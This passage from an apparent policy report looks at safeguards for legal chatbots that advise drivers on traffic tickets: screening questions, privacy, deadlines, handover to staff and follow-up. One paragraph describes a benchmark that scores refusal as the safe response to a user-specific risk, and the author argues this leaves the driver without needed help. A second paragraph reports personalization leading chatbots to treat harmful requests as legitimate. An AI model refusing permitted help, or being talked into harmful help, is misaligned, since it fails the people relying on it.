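Well-aimed questions closed more than half of the gap between an incomplete description and a complete one, but badly aimed questions were worse than asking none. When the models had to find the questions themselves, even the best model, given two tries, failed to ask a useful question in 26% of cases.

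A deployer with a narrow subject should therefore write the questions itself instead of leaving them to the model. *Intelligent Legal Assistant* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that shows users possible answers along with each question. This could help a driver who doesn't know which earlier convictions count. But *LexPilot* used another AI to play the user and measured predictions of court rulings, so it can't show how many missed deadlines such questions would prevent.

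Mohseni and Spanakis found that 31% of the conversations in which people sought legal guidance began with something else. A form that appears only at the start could annoy someone who just wants the court's address, and the chatbot might lose the answers before they matter. It would be better to ask the questions when the user first wants to know what to do.

Every question a chatbot asks gives users another chance to give up. It also creates a legal problem for the deployer, because in most US states anyone can give general legal information, but only a lawyer can give legal advice, which means applying the law to someone's situation. A chatbot that recommends contesting a ticket after learning that the driver has a commercial license has probably given legal advice. Escher and colleagues found that 21 of the 23 models they tested gave legal advice more often when the user merely stated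 a location.

Courts haven't settled whether the rules against unauthorized practice of law apply to chatbots. In *Nippon Life Insurance Co. v. OpenAI*, an insurer alleges that ChatGPT practiced law by advising a claimant and drafting dozens of her court filings. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT can't practice law because it is a tool, not a person. Until a court decides, a cautious deployer may avoid asking the questions that would protect a truck driver, but it could still tell every user about the federal bans for commercial drivers, since that is general information.

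### Do users volunteer the facts, and do models use them?

A deployer wouldn't need a list of questions if users described their circumstances without being asked. Kempermann and colleagues tested whether this would make answers about health and money safer. They added one, three or five facts about the user, such as income or debts, to each question. For highly vulnerable users, the average safety rating rose from 3 out of 7 to almost 4. That was still about a point below the rating from a judge who knew nothing about the user.

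The researchers also asked regular chatbot users which of 14 facts they would be most likely to mention, and asked professionals which ones mattered most for safe advice. The two groups' top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for money.

This seems encouraging, but the participants were ranking facts from a list, not writing a real question. In the small *LexPilot* experiment described earlier, students without legal training left out almost a third of the important details. Relevant facts may also be harder to recognize in legal questions. Most people realize that their income matters when they ask about a debt, but a driver asking about a ticket may not know that a two-year-old conviction matters.

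Models also have to use the facts well. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) defines a "user-specific unsafe response" as one that is safe for the general population but puts a particular group at risk. Telling a truck driver with an earlier conviction to pay a ticket on time fits this definition. The benchmark counts a model as safe if it recognizes the risk and refuses to answer. Refusing makes sense for some dangerous requests, but the driver would still have a deadline, so a better answer would explain the ban and how to contest the ticket.

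Personal details can also make a model less careful. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes how a chatbot that remembers a user's background can mistake a harmful request for a legitimate one. The study doesn't concern tickets, but a chatbot might make a similar mistake by helping a driver with a suspended license plan weekly drives to the hospital because the driver said they had to take a sick child there.

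### The privacy cost of asking

Asking about immigration status could protect a foreign student from a harmful guilty plea, but answering could also put the student at risk. An immigration lawyer in Escher and colleagues' audit objected when a chatbot asked about visa expiration, overstays, arrests and past removals. The confidentiality that covers what a client tells a lawyer doesn't extend to what a user tells a chatbot. Six other models in the audit asked whether the user or a relative had ever been deported.

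A court's chatbot might be a worse place to collect people's immigration status than a private company's. Its logs could become a list of noncitizens with traffic tickets, and immigration officials have already searched for foreign students in a crime database. Some people would also close the page when a government website asked about their status, and then miss the deadline.

A deployer can reduce this risk by not asking the question directly. The chatbot could tell everyone that noncitizens should speak to an immigration lawyer before pleading guilty. It could also combine several triggers in one question, such as "Do you have a commercial license, a visa, a probation officer or an unpaid ticket?" Everyone who answered "yes" would see the same warnings and a phone number, and the chatbot wouldn't record which trigger applied.

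A warning addressed to everyone is easy to skip, and a combined question gives the chatbot less information. If the deployer never records which users are noncitizens, it also can't check later whether they fared worse than other users. That loss is probably worth accepting, because a leak of immigration status could do more harm than the missing statistics. A commercial license is much less sensitive, so it makes sense to ask about it directly.

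### Quoting the court on deadlines

A chatbot can quote the court's own words on a deadline, link to the page and tell the user to compare the date with the latest notice. It shouldn't state the deadline from memory. The main drawback is that the deployer has to keep the sources up to date. Alaska's probate chatbot already links its answers to the court's pages, but this protects only users who open the links.

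Quoting an official source also doesn't supply what the source leaves out. California's statewide guide to traffic tickets doesn't mention arrest, and a court may have mailed a new date since the officer wrote the ticket. A court can instead have the driver enter the ticket number, then look up the current date in its own records. This costs more to build, and a general chatbot like ChatGPT usually can't search those records, so the chatbot should send the driver to a court that can.

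### Handing over to a person

When a user mentions a warrant, a visa or an earlier conviction, the chatbot can pass the conversation to a clerk or a legal-aid worker. Software could also flag such cases automatically. Mohseni and Spanakis trained small models to recognize when someone is seeking legal guidance, and suggest that these could identify conversations that may need a human. The best model classified about 86% of 200 conversations correctly. But it was trained to detect requests for guidance, not signs of danger, and the researchers didn't test handing conversations over to a person.

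Even at that accuracy, a danger detector would create a lot of work. Suppose 1,000 of a chatbot's 10,000 users have something serious at stake, and the detector correctly classifies 86% of each group. It would flag 860 of the users with serious problems, miss 140, and also flag 1,260 people who don't need help. Reviewing the 2,120 flagged conversations at ten minutes each would take about 353 hours of staff time, more than half of it spent on people with nothing serious at stake.

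Whether this is worth the money depends mostly on how much the staff can help. In the two-group example from the previous section, the chatbot made the 1,000 most exposed users $39,000 worse off in total. If handing those users over to staff only undid that harm, it would be worth up to $39 per person. If it also halved their original rate of missed deadlines, from 10% to 5%, it would be worth up to $234 per person.

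A handover also requires someone to be available. If the chatbot tells a driver on Friday evening to call on Monday and the deadline is Sunday, the handover has failed. A court could solve this by pausing the deadline for anyone waiting for a call, if state law allows it. A private company can't do that, so it needs to have staff outside office hours or at least clearly warn drivers to respond before the deadline.

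### Following up after the conversation

A deployer won't know whether its chatbot works unless it finds out what happened to the users. A court can match ticket numbers from the conversations to its dockets and count late fees, suspensions and warrants. It should keep counting for at least two years, because the extra jail bookings in Oklahoma County took 21 months to appear. A private company without access to the dockets can message users after the deadline to ask what happened, but the people who fared worst may not reply.

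This kind of tracking is hard. Utah's sandbox requires participants to report data, yet both the providers and the program's leaders described persistent problems with reporting. Of 51 authorized providers, 33 had reported at least one month of data by January 2024. Cornett and colleagues call the data on service quality "extremely limited". A small court could reasonably start with one measure, the share of chatbot users who miss their next deadline, and compare it with the share among similar drivers who didn't use the chatbot.

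The same follow-up can prevent harm if the court also sends a text reminder before the real deadline. If the reminder takes its date from the court's records, not from the conversation, someone with a wrong date would have a chance to notice. The evidence for reminders is much stronger than for the other safeguards here, although the trials didn't involve people whom a chatbot had misled. Reminders cost about 60 cents per person, or about $600 for the 1,000 drivers in the example at the start, which is far less than the cost of one lost job.

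### Warnings and false reassurance

Deployers can also warn users during the conversation. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested a browser extension in which a second AI checks each chatbot response and flags problems such as overconfidence or possibly invented information. The extension recorded these flags for one week without showing them to the 45 participants, then showed them in the second week.

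Almost everyone liked the extension, and 44 of 45 said it had made them more aware of possible harms. But it had little clear effect on their behavior. After a flagged response, they asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot 10.8% of the time when they could see the flag and 8.7% when they couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. They also reported less checking of other kinds in the second week, though only one of the five declines was clear. The study had no separate control group, so it can't show whether the extension caused any of these changes.

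The extension flagged about 44% of responses in the second week. Of the visible warnings that participants rated, they found a third unhelpful. If a deployer warned users this often about tickets, they might learn to ignore even an important warning. Only 13 of the conversations over the two weeks were about legal advice, so the study provides little evidence about legal questions.

Some participants also began to trust responses that had no flag. One felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged", and four of the five people whose overall trust in chatbots rose gave a similar reason. That trust would be dangerous for a truck driver. The extension looks for problems in the conversation itself, so it might not flag an accurate answer about how to pay a ticket, even if paying would put the driver out of work for two months.

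Screening questions could have the same effect. A driver whose answers trigger no warning may conclude that the ticket is harmless and stop reading the court's letters. Some answers will also be wrong. If the state mailed a driver's license suspension notice to an old address, the driver will honestly report no other problems. The chatbot should therefore never tell users that they have nothing to worry about, and a court that can check its own records for missed dates and warrants should do so rather than rely on the driver's memory.
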